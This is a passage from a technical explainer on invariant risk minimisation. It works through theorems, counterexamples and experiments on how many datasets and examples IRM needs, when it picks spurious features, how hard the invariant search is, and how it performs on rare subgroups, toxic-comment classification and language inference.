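Roughly, this means that each dataset adds information the others lack. For any choice of weights, the covariances between the resulting errors and the d inputs form a vector in each dataset. The datasets are in general position if, for every choice of weights other than the true ones, these vectors span more than d − r dimensions. A classifier is best in a dataset only when its errors are uncorrelated with everything the representation keeps. Wrong weights could therefore be best in every dataset only if all their vectors lay within the d − r dimensions that the representation discards, which is impossible because the vectors span more dimensions than that.

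Two random halves of one dataset give the same vector, so the second half adds nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this kind of redundancy almost never occurs if the datasets' covariances can take any values. That assumption may not hold for datasets from hospitals that buy the same scanners.

The formula gives a minimum of more than nine datasets for a representation that keeps three combinations of nine inputs, and more than 10,000 for one that keeps 100 combinations of the pixels in a 10,000-pixel image. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, since two datasets were often enough in their experiments.

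### More datasets than changing features

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a sharper threshold using their general version of the two-feature model, with features mixed linearly and unlimited data from each dataset. The threshold depends on d_e, the number of features whose relation to the label changes across datasets, rather than on the number of pixels.

- With more than d_e datasets, and barring certain coincidences among their means and variances, any linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and gives a useful classifier ignores the changing features.
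- With d_e datasets or fewer, if their mean vectors are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses changing features, and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

With fewer datasets than the threshold, IRM therefore returns a wrong answer even if the optimisation is perfect. For three core features and six changing ones, this result requires seven datasets, whereas the earlier formula requires ten. With one dataset from each of five hospitals, IRM can rule out at most four changing features.

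To see what goes wrong, add a second source feature to the two-feature model, with its own strength and its own independent noise of variance 1. Suppose a model trains on hospitals A and B only:

| Hospital | Strength of first source feature | Strength of second | Strength of their sum | Accuracy, core feature | Accuracy, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 84% | 98% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 84% | 98% |
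| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 84% | 98% |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | 84% | 8% |

Both source features change between hospitals A and B, but their sum has the same strength at both. The same classifier is therefore best for the sum at both hospitals, so it satisfies IRM's constraint, and it is much more accurate than the core feature. Combining the sum with the core feature gives 99% accuracy at A and B, and IRM selects this combination over the core feature alone. At hospital D, the combination is only 20% accurate.

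Adding hospital C to the training data does not change the result, because its strengths lie on the line between A's and B's. Adding D, whose strengths lie off that line, leaves only the core feature.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor like the sum, which uses only changing features, is more accurate than the invariant predictor wherever its signal is stronger, provided the labels aren't too unbalanced. They expect this to be common when there are far fewer datasets than changing features, because that leaves more combinations of those features to choose from.

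Their simulation, which had three core features and six changing ones, matched the threshold. The core features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the changing ones allowed 99.8% on familiar data. With up to six training datasets, IRM usually did about as well as ERM and failed just as badly when the changing relations reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the invariant predictor. However, training often ended at the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty and the learning rate carefully, so having enough datasets doesn't ensure that IRM finds the invariant predictor.

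### Non-linear networks

In a linear model, each additional dataset rules out some wrong solutions for all inputs, but a flexible network can behave well near the training datasets and differently elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues build such a predictor by drawing a ball around each training dataset's examples in the space of features that change between datasets. The predictor uses only the core features inside the balls and makes the same predictions as ERM outside them.

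When there are many changing features, almost all the training examples lie inside the balls. With 100 such features, the theorem's bound allows balls for which the predictor differs from the invariant one on about four training examples in a million, so IRM's penalty is tiny. But on a new dataset far from all the balls, the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM, and nearly all of these predictions are wrong if the changing relations reverse strongly enough.

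The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but training may not find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction needs datasets that barely overlap, so that the representation can encode where each one lies. X-ray datasets could meet this condition, because networks can identify the hospital almost perfectly. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the problem would disappear if the training datasets covered the whole range of possible datasets, but that ERM should then do just as well.

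### A false solution under squared error

The two-feature model has one changing feature, so two datasets with different β should be enough. They are enough for IRMv1 with the log loss, but not with squared error, as the earlier example with β = 1 and 2 showed.

Take a score with weight a on the core feature and b on the source feature, and let t = a + bβ, which is the average of the score times the label. The average squared score is t² + a² + b². If we multiply the score by w, the squared error is

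1 − 2wt + w²(t² + a² + b²),

which is lowest at w = t/(t² + a² + b²). The penalty is zero when this best multiplier is 1, that is, when

t − t² = a² + b².

For datasets with β = 1 and β = 0.5, three pairs of weights satisfy this equation in both. One is (0, 0), which predicts nothing and which the loss term rules out. The others are the invariant solution (0.5, 0) and a false one, (2/13, 6/13), or about (0.154, 0.462). Pooled least squares, which has no penalty, is shown for comparison:

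| Weights | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 0.5 | Average loss | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 0.5 | Accuracy, β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| False (0.154, 0.462) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 90% | 79% | 6% |
| Pooled (0.395, 0.279) | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 92% | 87% | 37% |

The invariant solution and the false one score equally under IRMv1, since both have zero penalty and the same average loss. The false solution relies on the source feature three times as much as on the core feature, and it does far worse than pooled training when the relation reverses.

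The tie depends on the core feature's noise. If that noise has variance 2 instead of 1, the invariant solution's average loss rises to 0.67, while weights of (0.2, 0.4) still have zero penalty and an average loss of 0.50. The IRMv1 objective is then lower for this false solution than for the invariant one.

A third dataset with a different β removes the problem. For fixed weights, t − t² = a² + b² is a quadratic equation in t, so at most two values of t satisfy it. If b isn't zero, three different values of β give three different values of t, so at least one dataset has a nonzero penalty.

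With the log loss, the best multiplier keeps rising as t increases, so two datasets with different β can't have the same best multiplier unless b is zero. With squared error, it rises and then falls, so two datasets on opposite sides of the peak can have the same one. The original form of IRM, in which the final classifier can be any function, also needs only two datasets here, even with squared error. It compares the average label at every value of the score, and these averages differ between the datasets unless b is zero.

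### When more datasets of the same kind don't help

In other problems, adding datasets doesn't remove the false solution. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour. Each bit agrees with the label except in a fixed share of cases. With the original error rates, IRMv1's constraint picks the invariant predictor. They then made shape the better clue, wrong only 10% of the time instead of 25%, with colour wrong in 20% of cases in one training dataset and 25% in the other. These are the losses, measured as half the squared error:

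| Method | Training, colour 20% wrong | Training, colour 25% wrong | Test, colour 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1's constraint, met exactly | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| IRM with any final classifier | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictor that IRMv1's constraint selects relies on colour more than ERM's does, and strengthening the penalty increases that reliance. All three trained predictors still give the same yes-or-no answers, so they have the same accuracy. Their confidence differs, and IRMv1's predictor is overconfident when colour agrees with shape.

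Kamath and colleagues show that adding more datasets in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time would not change the answer, however many were added. For a fixed predictor, the slope that IRMv1 penalises is a linear function of how often colour is wrong, so if it is zero in two datasets with different error rates for colour, it is zero in all of them, including the test data. In the two-feature model the corresponding expression is quadratic in β, which is why a third dataset helped there.

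Switching to the log loss doesn't always fix this either. The same failure occurs when shape is wrong 5% of the time in both datasets and colour is wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The original form of IRM does work in the two-bit problem, where any two different datasets rule out every predictor except the one based on shape and a useless one that always predicts zero.

The failure was milder in real networks. IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM across 100 random settings on the original Colored MNIST, but about the same loss with the altered proportions. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

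A method can identify every invariant predictor correctly and still choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two invariant predictors based on different features. The first has the same loss in every dataset. IRM chooses the second, which has a lower loss than the first in the training datasets but a higher loss in some new datasets because its feature is less informative there.

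Their example of sampling error is more worrying for anyone with small datasets. They took three versions of the two-bit problem in which IRMv1's constraint works, then changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, about as much as random sampling might. The only predictor that still met the constraint exactly was the one that always predicts zero. The penalty therefore has to allow some violation of the constraint and become stricter only as the datasets grow.

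An invariance found in training also has to hold in new datasets. If datasets vary smoothly with some underlying quantity, such as the age of a scanner, a relation could stay fixed over the range seen in training but change beyond it. Kamath and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the probabilities are analytic functions of that quantity, so their values on any short interval determine their values everywhere. Two datasets are then almost always enough for the original form of IRM if there are finitely many possible inputs. Their proof for IRMv1's weaker test requires infinitely many datasets.

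### Comparing scores within each label

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) traces IRMv1's false solutions to the way it compares datasets. With squared error, IRMv1 requires the average product of score and label to equal the average squared score in each dataset. But the average squared score varies between datasets, so meeting this requirement in every dataset doesn't make either average the same across them.

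MRI uses a kind of invariance that complements IRM's. IRM requires the average label, given the score, to be the same in every dataset, whereas MRI requires the average score, given the label, to be the same. The practical version of MRI requires only that the average of the score times the label be equal across datasets.

In the two-feature model, that average is t = a + bβ. Two datasets with different β have the same average only if b is zero, so there is no false solution. In the two-bit problem, the same condition rules out every predictor except shape, at least among predictors whose score changes sign when both bits flip. The condition is linear in the weights, so with squared error or log loss a linear model has a single optimum, which gradient descent can find from any starting point.

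Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor if there are more datasets than spurious features and the features' average products with the label are in general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for IRM is the same, so MRI doesn't reduce the number of datasets needed. MRI's advantage is that its guarantee holds for the practical version of the method and doesn't require normal noise or two-valued labels.

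However, it requires the frequency of each label and the distribution of the core features to be the same in every dataset. That excludes a pool in which 34% of one hospital's images and 1% of another's have the label "pneumonia", unless the engineer first balances them. There is also no proof for non-linear networks, so the evidence there comes from experiments. These results are for a version of Colored MNIST in which shape is right 90% of the time and colour is right in 100% and 80% of the training cases but only 10% of the test cases:

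| Method | Test log loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI, ordinary penalty | 0.40 | 86% |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 0.29 | 90% |
| ERM with colour made uninformative | 0.24 | 94% |

The augmented Lagrangian is an optimisation method that keeps a running total of how far the model has violated the constraint, so it doesn't need a very large penalty. It raised IRMv1's accuracy by 39 points, to slightly above MRI's, which means the optimiser had caused much of IRMv1's poor performance. MRI still had a lower loss, meaning that its confidence was more appropriate. On two benchmarks of real photographs, VLCS and Terra Incognita, neither method improved significantly on ERM. Huh and Baidya suggest that the datasets in these benchmarks overlap too little.

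### Variety matters more than number

An extra dataset can add nothing, as with hospital C. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the datasets differ by their separation, γ. Given an example's core features, each spurious feature has an expected value in each dataset. The feature's gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of these values, and γ is the root mean square, over the examples, of the largest gap among the features.

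In the main model, the label is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, and each spurious feature is the label times a strength that depends on the dataset, plus noise. In this model, γ is the largest difference in any one feature's strength between two datasets. For example, strengths of 1 and 0.5 give γ = 0.5.

If γ is zero in this model, every dataset has the same spurious relations, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no amount of data can identify the invariant part.

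A large γ isn't sufficient, because it reflects only the feature that varies most. Hospitals A and B have γ = 1, yet the sum of their source features doesn't vary at all. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use a matrix that covers every direction:

F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of datasets,

where μ_e lists the strengths of the spurious features in dataset e. The smallest eigenvalue of F measures the variation in the direction where the datasets differ least:

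| Training hospitals | γ | Smallest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and D | 3 | 3 |

If the smallest eigenvalue is above zero, the datasets identify the invariant part, except in rare coincidences. This usually requires at least one more dataset than there are spurious features, which matches Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. Fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

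With limited data, the amount of variation also determines how many examples are needed. Suppose that the model has d inputs and k core directions, and that the datasets vary in every spurious direction by an amount comparable to γ. Under further assumptions about normal distributions and well-behaved estimates, the critical number of examples per dataset is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where E is the number of datasets. With less than half this number, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice as many, some method succeeds, though it may be too slow to use.

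Because γ is squared, datasets whose strengths differ by 0.1 need 25 times as many examples as datasets whose strengths differ by 0.5. Multiplying the formula by E gives the total number of examples, which doesn't depend on E. Dividing the same examples among more datasets therefore helps only if the resulting datasets vary more in strength.

The same pattern appeared in simulations with 20 features, four of them core. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of core features among the four that a method selected. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 20%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%. Their default setting had only four datasets for 16 spurious features, far below the threshold. Recovery was still possible because each feature was a separate column, so a method could test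 features one at a time. This does not work for images, whose features are not separated into individual pixels.

The benchmark results are less clear. On Colored MNIST, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%, but ERM's also rose, from 54% to 76%, so most of the benefit of variety didn't depend on using an invariant method. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the "high diversity" setting removed a spurious correlation that the datasets had shared. This weakened the shortcut, which would improve results even if variety had no effect.

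Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each learned feature's correlation with the label in every dataset, then finding each feature's range across datasets. If most of the ranges are small, they recommend looking for different datasets before collecting more examples from similar ones. The check takes little effort, but it examines one feature at a time, so it can miss a combination like the sum at hospitals A and B.

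### The cost of the search

Even when the data identify the invariant part, finding it may take too much computation. Gu and colleagues proved that searching for an invariant subset of variables is NP-hard, even when the covariances are known exactly. Their proof reduces 3SAT, a standard hard problem, to this search.

3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃". Seven of the eight possible combinations of values for a clause's three parts satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one variable for each of these seven, plus one extra variable for the whole problem, so 100 clauses give 701 variables. In the first dataset, all the variables are uncorrelated and have a weight of 1. In the second, variables that stand for contradictory choices are correlated, which changes their weights.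 A subset keeps the same weights in both datasets only if it contains the extra variable and exactly one choice for each clause, with no contradictions. Finding an invariant subset therefore solves the 3SAT problem.

Each solution of the 3SAT problem corresponds to exactly one invariant subset, so the search remains hard even when there is only one right answer. The search is also hard when the variables in one dataset are completely uncorrelated, or when each variable is correlated with only a few others. Finding an approximate answer is hard too. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a relative error below d^(−ε), for any fixed ε above zero, where d is the number of variables.

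In easier cases, Gu and colleagues' compromise between pooled regression and the causal solution avoids the full search. It minimises the pooled squared error plus a penalty on each variable:

(1/E) Σ_e E_e[(y − b·x)²] + λ Σ_j w_j |b_j|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and w_j measures how much the best prediction from variable j differs between datasets. If the true causes are uncorrelated with one another in every dataset, the method can compute w_j from variable j alone. It then needs one small regression per variable and dataset instead of a search through 2^d subsets. With a large enough λ, it recovers the true weights, provided the datasets identify them. A more general version also considers variable j together with others. This takes longer but relies on weaker assumptions, and at the limit it is as slow as the full search.

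In the two-feature model, the best weight on the core feature alone is 0.5 in every dataset, so the method doesn't penalise that feature. The best weight on the source feature alone is β/(β² + 1), which is 0.5 when β is 1 and 0.4 when β is 0.5, so the method penalises it with those two datasets. But the weight is also 0.4 when β is 2. The method therefore wouldn't penalise the source feature if the two datasets had β values of 2 and 0.5, even though β differs more between them, because these datasets don't meet the condition for identifying the true weights by linear regression.

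Zhou and colleagues prove a different kind of hardness result, about finding the invariant direction from samples. They assume that no fast algorithm can solve a certain problem in which an unknown combination of a few variables, out of many, predicts the label. They then add one spurious feature whose strength differs between datasets. An exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem. This holds with only two datasets and a large γ.

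The result depends on that assumption, which Zhou and colleagues don't derive from better-known conjectures. The hidden combination is also just as hard to find before they add the spurious feature, so the proof doesn't show that the difficulty comes from removing spurious relations. Gu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for that, because ordinary regression is easy in the same setting.

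Both are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast and correct on every possible pool, but they don't show how often real pools are hard. An analyst with twenty measured variables can check every subset, and software regularly solves large 3SAT problems that arise in practice. Among the conditions under which Zhou and colleagues say efficient methods should work is that the correlation between spurious features and the label differs clearly across datasets, while the correlation between core features and the label does not. They think this is roughly true of Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. Neither result applies directly to deep networks trained on images.

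They do give an engineer another explanation to consider when an invariant method fails. A better algorithm won't help if the datasets barely differ, but if they differ a great deal, the method may have failed because the search is too difficult. Zhou and colleagues propose running more thorough searches on the same data. On their artificial problems, accuracy rose steadily from simple filtering to exhaustive search, and the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

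## What invariant risk minimisation guarantees when a subgroup is rare

IRM's theorems guarantee that, with enough datasets in general position, the same final classifier is best for the learned features in every dataset, including new ones of the same kind. This classifier is best on average over a whole dataset, so the theorems don't guarantee how well it performs on a small subgroup, such as the few diseased patients at a hospital where the disease is uncommon.

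The main theorems, by Arjovsky and colleagues and by Rosenfeld and colleagues, also assume unlimited data from each dataset, so the losses and penalties are exact. This assumption is least realistic for rare subgroups.

### A subgroup that is equally rare everywhere

Suppose the earlier pool, in which β is 1 for 90% of the examples and −1 for the rest, comes from two hospitals with the same 90/10 mixture. The pooled solution, with weights of 0.405 and 0.238, is then also the best linear solution at each hospital. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and because it also has the lowest average loss, IRM returns it however large the penalty is. The model is right for 91% of the majority and 64% of the minority, the same as with ERM.

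Now suppose the minority makes up 5% of one hospital's examples and 15% of the other's. The average β, m, is then 0.9 at the first and 0.7 at the second. For a score with weight a on the core feature and b on the source feature, the average product of score and label is a + bm, and the average squared score is 2a² + 2b² + 2abm. With squared error, IRMv1's penalty is zero when these two averages are equal at both hospitals. Subtracting one hospital's equation from the other's leaves b = 2ab, so either b is 0 or a is 1/2. If a is 1/2, either hospital's equation reduces to 2b² = 0, so b is again 0. The only weights with zero penalty are therefore (0, 0), which predict nothing, and the core-only weights (0.5, 0), which are right for 84% of both groups.

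A ten-point difference in the minority's share can therefore be enough in principle, but the penalty it produces is tiny. At the pooled solution, the slope that IRMv1 penalises is about 0.009 at each hospital, and its square is 0.00008. The pooled solution's average loss is 0.40 and the core-only weights' is 0.50, so λ has to exceed about 1,150 before the core-only weights score better.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that the best predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint relies on a function of the spurious features if that function is useful and has the same relation to the label in every group of training data.

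### The same score with different error rates

Even when the datasets differ enough, IRM's constraint only fixes what a score means. If 80% of the patients with a high score are ill at one hospital, 80% of those with a high score must be ill at the other. This doesn't give the two hospitals equal error rates, as a score with just two values shows:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 30% |
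| Patients with a high score | 50% | 17% |
| Ill among those with a high score | 80% | 80% |
| Ill among those with a low score | 20% | 20% |
| Ill patients with a high score | 80% | 44% |
| Healthy patients with a high score | 20% | 5% |

The score satisfies the constraint exactly, but a doctor who relied on it would miss a fifth of the ill patients at A and more than half at B.

Chen and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the groups are formed from the spurious features and labels, and label frequencies differ between groups. Unless a predictor is always right, it can't both satisfy the invariance constraint and give predictions that don't depend on the spurious feature among patients with the same true label.

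A classifier can also do worse on a subgroup because the subgroup's core features are less informative. Suppose the noise in the core feature has variance 4 instead of 1 for a tenth of the patients at each hospital, perhaps because they were too ill to hold still for the X-ray. A core-only classifier is right for 84% of the other patients but only 69% of these. The penalty doesn't detect the difference, and no training objective could remove it if the classifier uses only that feature. Classifying these patients more accurately would require better images or another source of information.

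### Too few examples to measure the penalty

IRMv1 squares an estimate of each dataset's slope. With limited data the estimate is noisy, and squaring it adds its variance, so the measured penalty is positive on average even when the true penalty is zero. At the core-only weights, the estimated slope is half the average of ε² − 1 over n examples, where ε is the core feature's noise, and the estimate's variance is 0.5/n. With 1,000 examples per hospital, the measured penalty averages 0.0005, about six times the true penalty of 0.00008 for the pooled solution at the hospitals where the minority makes up 5% and 15%. The true penalty exceeds this noise only with more than about 6,000 examples per hospital.

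Sampling error can also create a false solution. Kamath and colleagues call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling". Suppose the average product of the source feature and the label is 0.88 in the first hospital's sample instead of 0.90, and every other average is exact. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of this average is 0.035, so an error of 0.02 would be unremarkable. Weights of about (0.45, 0.17) now have zero penalty at both hospitals and a lower loss than the core-only weights (0.42 compared with 0.50). IRMv1 would choose them, although they predict the label correctly for only 72% of the minority. An equal error in the other direction creates no such solution.

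The original formula weights every dataset equally, so a small hospital's noisy penalty has as much influence as a large hospital's precise one. Weighting by size reduces the noise but can make the small hospital's penalty too small to affect the result. Suppose β is 1 at a hospital with 99% of the examples and −1 at a hospital with the other 1%. Weights of 1/3 on each feature are best for the large hospital and no better than guessing at the small one. Their squared slope at the small hospital is 0.20, which weighting by size reduces to 0.002. λ then has to exceed 80 before the core-only weights score better, whereas a λ of 0.8 would be enough if the small hospital's penalty counted in full.

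Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, gave the first analysis of how many examples IRM needs. They use the size-weighted version and limit the penalty to at most ε instead of requiring it to be zero. Their simplest results are for a finite list of H candidate models, with squared error:

| Setting | Method | Number of examples that suffices | Finds the invariant predictor |
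|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs shift | ERM | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ) | Yes |
| Only the inputs shift | IRM | The larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4H/δ) and (16K⁴/ε²) log(2/δ) | Yes |
| Some features are spurious | ERM | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ) | No |
| Some features are spurious | IRM | (16K⁴/ε²) log(2H/δ) | Approximately |

Here ν is the allowed excess loss, δ is the probability of failure, and L and K are upper limits on the loss and its slope. When only the inputs shift and the list of models is long, IRM and ERM need about the same number of examples, so IRM has no clear advantage. When some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, ERM needs no more data than before to reach the lowest pooled loss, but it reaches the wrong model, even with unlimited data.

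In the linear case, IRM's weights are within √ε of the correct ones. The number of examples needed grows with 1/ε², so halving that distance takes 16 times as many examples. The theorem also requires more variation between datasets when one is small. For two datasets of equal size, the theorem's measure of variation must be at least 0.25. If one supplies only 1% of the examples, the minimum rises to 12.5. The total number of examples can therefore seem sufficient even when the smallest dataset doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

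Ahuja and colleagues also compared IRM and ERM on three new versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. When they created the colour relation by selecting images, so that only the inputs shifted, the two methods did about equally well. When a hidden factor linked colour and label, test error was 45% for IRM and 70% for ERM. Guessing would give 50%, so IRM avoided most of the harm from colour but learned little about shape.

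Two papers from September 2026 propose bounds for small datasets, but for pooled training and regularised models, not for IRM. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) claims that the number of examples needed from each dataset is A/E + B, where E is the number of datasets, and A and B depend on the accuracy required. More datasets would reduce the number needed from each, but never below B. However, the proof reverses an inequality. It assumes that the best single classifier for the pool has a training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each dataset, but the separate classifiers always do at least as well. If half the datasets require the opposite answers to the other half, any single classifier is wrong on half of the pool, no matter how many examples there are.

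The other paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), claims that a stronger penalty on complex models gives tighter bounds when data are scarce. This is plausible, but the paper's bound is too strong because its proof multiplies the error by the number of examples without also multiplying the constant that limits how much one dataset can change the loss. Neither paper bounds the error of a rare subgroup.

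### When the network fits every example

More data per dataset won't help if the network is large enough to memorise all of it. With the log loss, a correctly classified example with a score of size z has a slope of −z/(1 + e^z). When z is 10, the network is 99.995% confident, the loss is 0.00005 and the squared slope is 0.0000002. Even with a λ of 10,000, the penalty is only 0.002. It then barely distinguishes a network that relies on the lungs from one that relies on the hospital and has memorised the exceptions.

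Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the problem isn't limited to IRM's penalty. Their model resembles the two-feature one, but the core and spurious signals lie along unknown directions in an input with far more dimensions than there are examples. There are two training datasets, and the spurious signal has strength 1 in the first and θ in the second. In new data, its strength can be anything from −1 to 1. Wald and colleagues show that, for suitable settings, three things hold, each with at least 99% probability:

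- Some classifier fits every training example with a margin to spare.
- A method that doesn't insist on fitting every example can learn a classifier with very low error at every strength of the spurious signal.
- Any method that does fit every example with a margin has an error of at least 50% at some strength.

In this setting, some invariant classifier fits all the training data, but many other classifiers fit equally well, and the data can't be used to tell them apart. With so many dimensions, a method can learn only from directions that the training examples span. To classify every example from the first dataset with the required margin, it has to add many of those examples together, which also adds up the spurious signal they share.

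The result is strongest when one dataset is much smaller than the other (less than about 1/4,600 of the size, by the theorem's constants). It then holds for any θ, even if the core signal is about as strong as the spurious one. With 1,000 examples in each dataset, the theorem holds only for a weaker core signal, and only if the second dataset doesn't reverse the spurious signal by more than about 1% of its strength in the first. These constants may well be loose. In Wald and colleagues' simulations, several popular methods for removing spurious features did fit all the training data when the model was large.

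Fitting the training data too easily can also leave useful invariant features unlearned. Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, give the example of a network that recognises ducks by their webbed feet, which are a reliable clue but fail when ducks are swimming and their feet are out of sight. Once the feet are enough to fit every group's training data, little loss remains to make the network learn the beak and tail. Kim and colleagues modify group DRO to look for parameters at which every group's loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. They argue that this encourages the network to use more of the invariant features.

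IRMv1's penalty can also push training in the wrong direction. Qiao and Low show that, for a single example, the gradient of the IRMv1 objective is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a coefficient that can be negative. Writing σ for the logistic function, the coefficient is

1 − 2λ · z · σ(−z) · (1 − z · σ(z)).

With λ = 100 and a correct but unsure score of z = 0.5, the coefficient is about −25, so training takes a step 25 times as large as usual away from the right answer. When λ is large, the coefficient is negative for nearly all z between 0 and 1.28. Training pushes these scores back towards zero and pushes larger ones up towards the region where the penalty vanishes. Both changes reduce the penalty without making the network more invariant. Averaging over a whole dataset weakens the effect, but Qiao and Low observed that IRM's loss typically didn't converge even for the best-performing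 models.

Most proposed remedies stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly or change how training optimises the penalty. Wald and colleagues propose a two-stage method that learns a nearly invariant classifier in their setting. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) reports that every version of IRM it tested did better with small batches than with the large ones most studies had used. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) found that IRMv1's results depended heavily on λ and on how long the network first trained with plain ERM. The method it proposes balances the losses of ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx, and its results varied much less with the length of that first phase.

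*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) applies the penalty to extrapolated distributions as well as the observed ones. On Colored MNIST, the methods it compared had similar training penalties but clearly different test results, and extrapolation improved those results. A low training penalty is therefore not evidence that a network is invariant.

### Toxic comments

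Adragna, Creager and colleagues tested IRM on online news comments in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020). Annotators had marked each comment as toxic or not, and as being about particular identities or not. For each identity, the researchers built two training datasets in which comments about the identity were mostly toxic and other comments mostly weren't. The rare subgroups were the exceptions, meaning non-toxic comments about the identity and toxic comments that weren't about it. These made up 20% of one training dataset, 10% of the other and 90% of the test set. Each dataset had equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. A frozen language model turned the comments into numbers, and ERM and IRM each trained a linear classifier on those numbers.

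| Identity | Familiar data: ERM | Familiar data: IRM | Reversed data: ERM | Reversed data: IRM | Error gap: ERM | Error gap: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

The error gap is the difference in error rate between comments about the identity and other comments, in percentage points, averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments. IRM reduced it by 14 to 20 points for three identities but hardly at all for the fourth. If accuracy within each subgroup was the same in both sets of data, the first row implies that accuracy on the exceptions, such as harmless comments about Black people, rose from about 43% to 55%. That is still close to guessing, and well below the 80%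 that Adragna and colleagues estimated a fully invariant model could reach. They also used the test set to help choose the settings.

They then tried to find out what IRM had learned. When they represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, IRM reached 62% on the reversed data. When they used the average, which removes most information about the comment's length, IRM fell to 50% on both familiar and reversed data. They concluded that IRM had probably been relying on length, which doesn't make a comment toxic but was related to toxicity in the same way in all the datasets. Because this relation didn't vary in training, the penalty didn't discourage IRM from using it. Length would be a poor guide to toxicity on a site that limits comment length.

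### Judging whether one sentence follows from another

Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), tested IRM on three increasingly realistic versions of language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. The first version was an artificial task with single letters, on which IRM scored 100% on reversed data and ERM 0%. For the second, they added misleading markers to real sentence pairs and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model. When the markers always misled, IRM scored 83.5% and ERM 79.2%, while a model trained without markers scored 88.9%.

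In the last step they used clues that were already in the data. One was wording in the second sentence that predicts the answer, such as "not", which appears in many contradictions. The other was word overlap between the two sentences, which makes it more likely that the second follows from the first. To vary a clue's strength between datasets, they trained a separate model on the clue alone and sorted the sentence pairs by whether that model was right. They then mixed the pairs so that the clue predicted the correct answer for 70% of the affected pairs in one dataset and 90% in the other.

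| Test examples | Wording clue: ERM | Wording clue: IRM | Overlap clue: ERM | Overlap clue: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue points to the right label | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| No clue | 84.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Clue misleads | 62.6 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

On the misleading examples, IRM gained 2.5 points in accuracy for the wording clue and 1.4 points in macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, for the overlap clue. These gains were about as large as the variation in its results between training runs. On two outside test sets, IRM did no better than ERM.

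Part of the remaining gap can't be due to the training method. Human annotators agreed with one another much less on the examples where the wording clue misled, so the correct answer was probably harder to determine from the sentences. These examples are like the patients with noisier X-rays, and no invariance penalty would raise performance on them to match performance on the rest.

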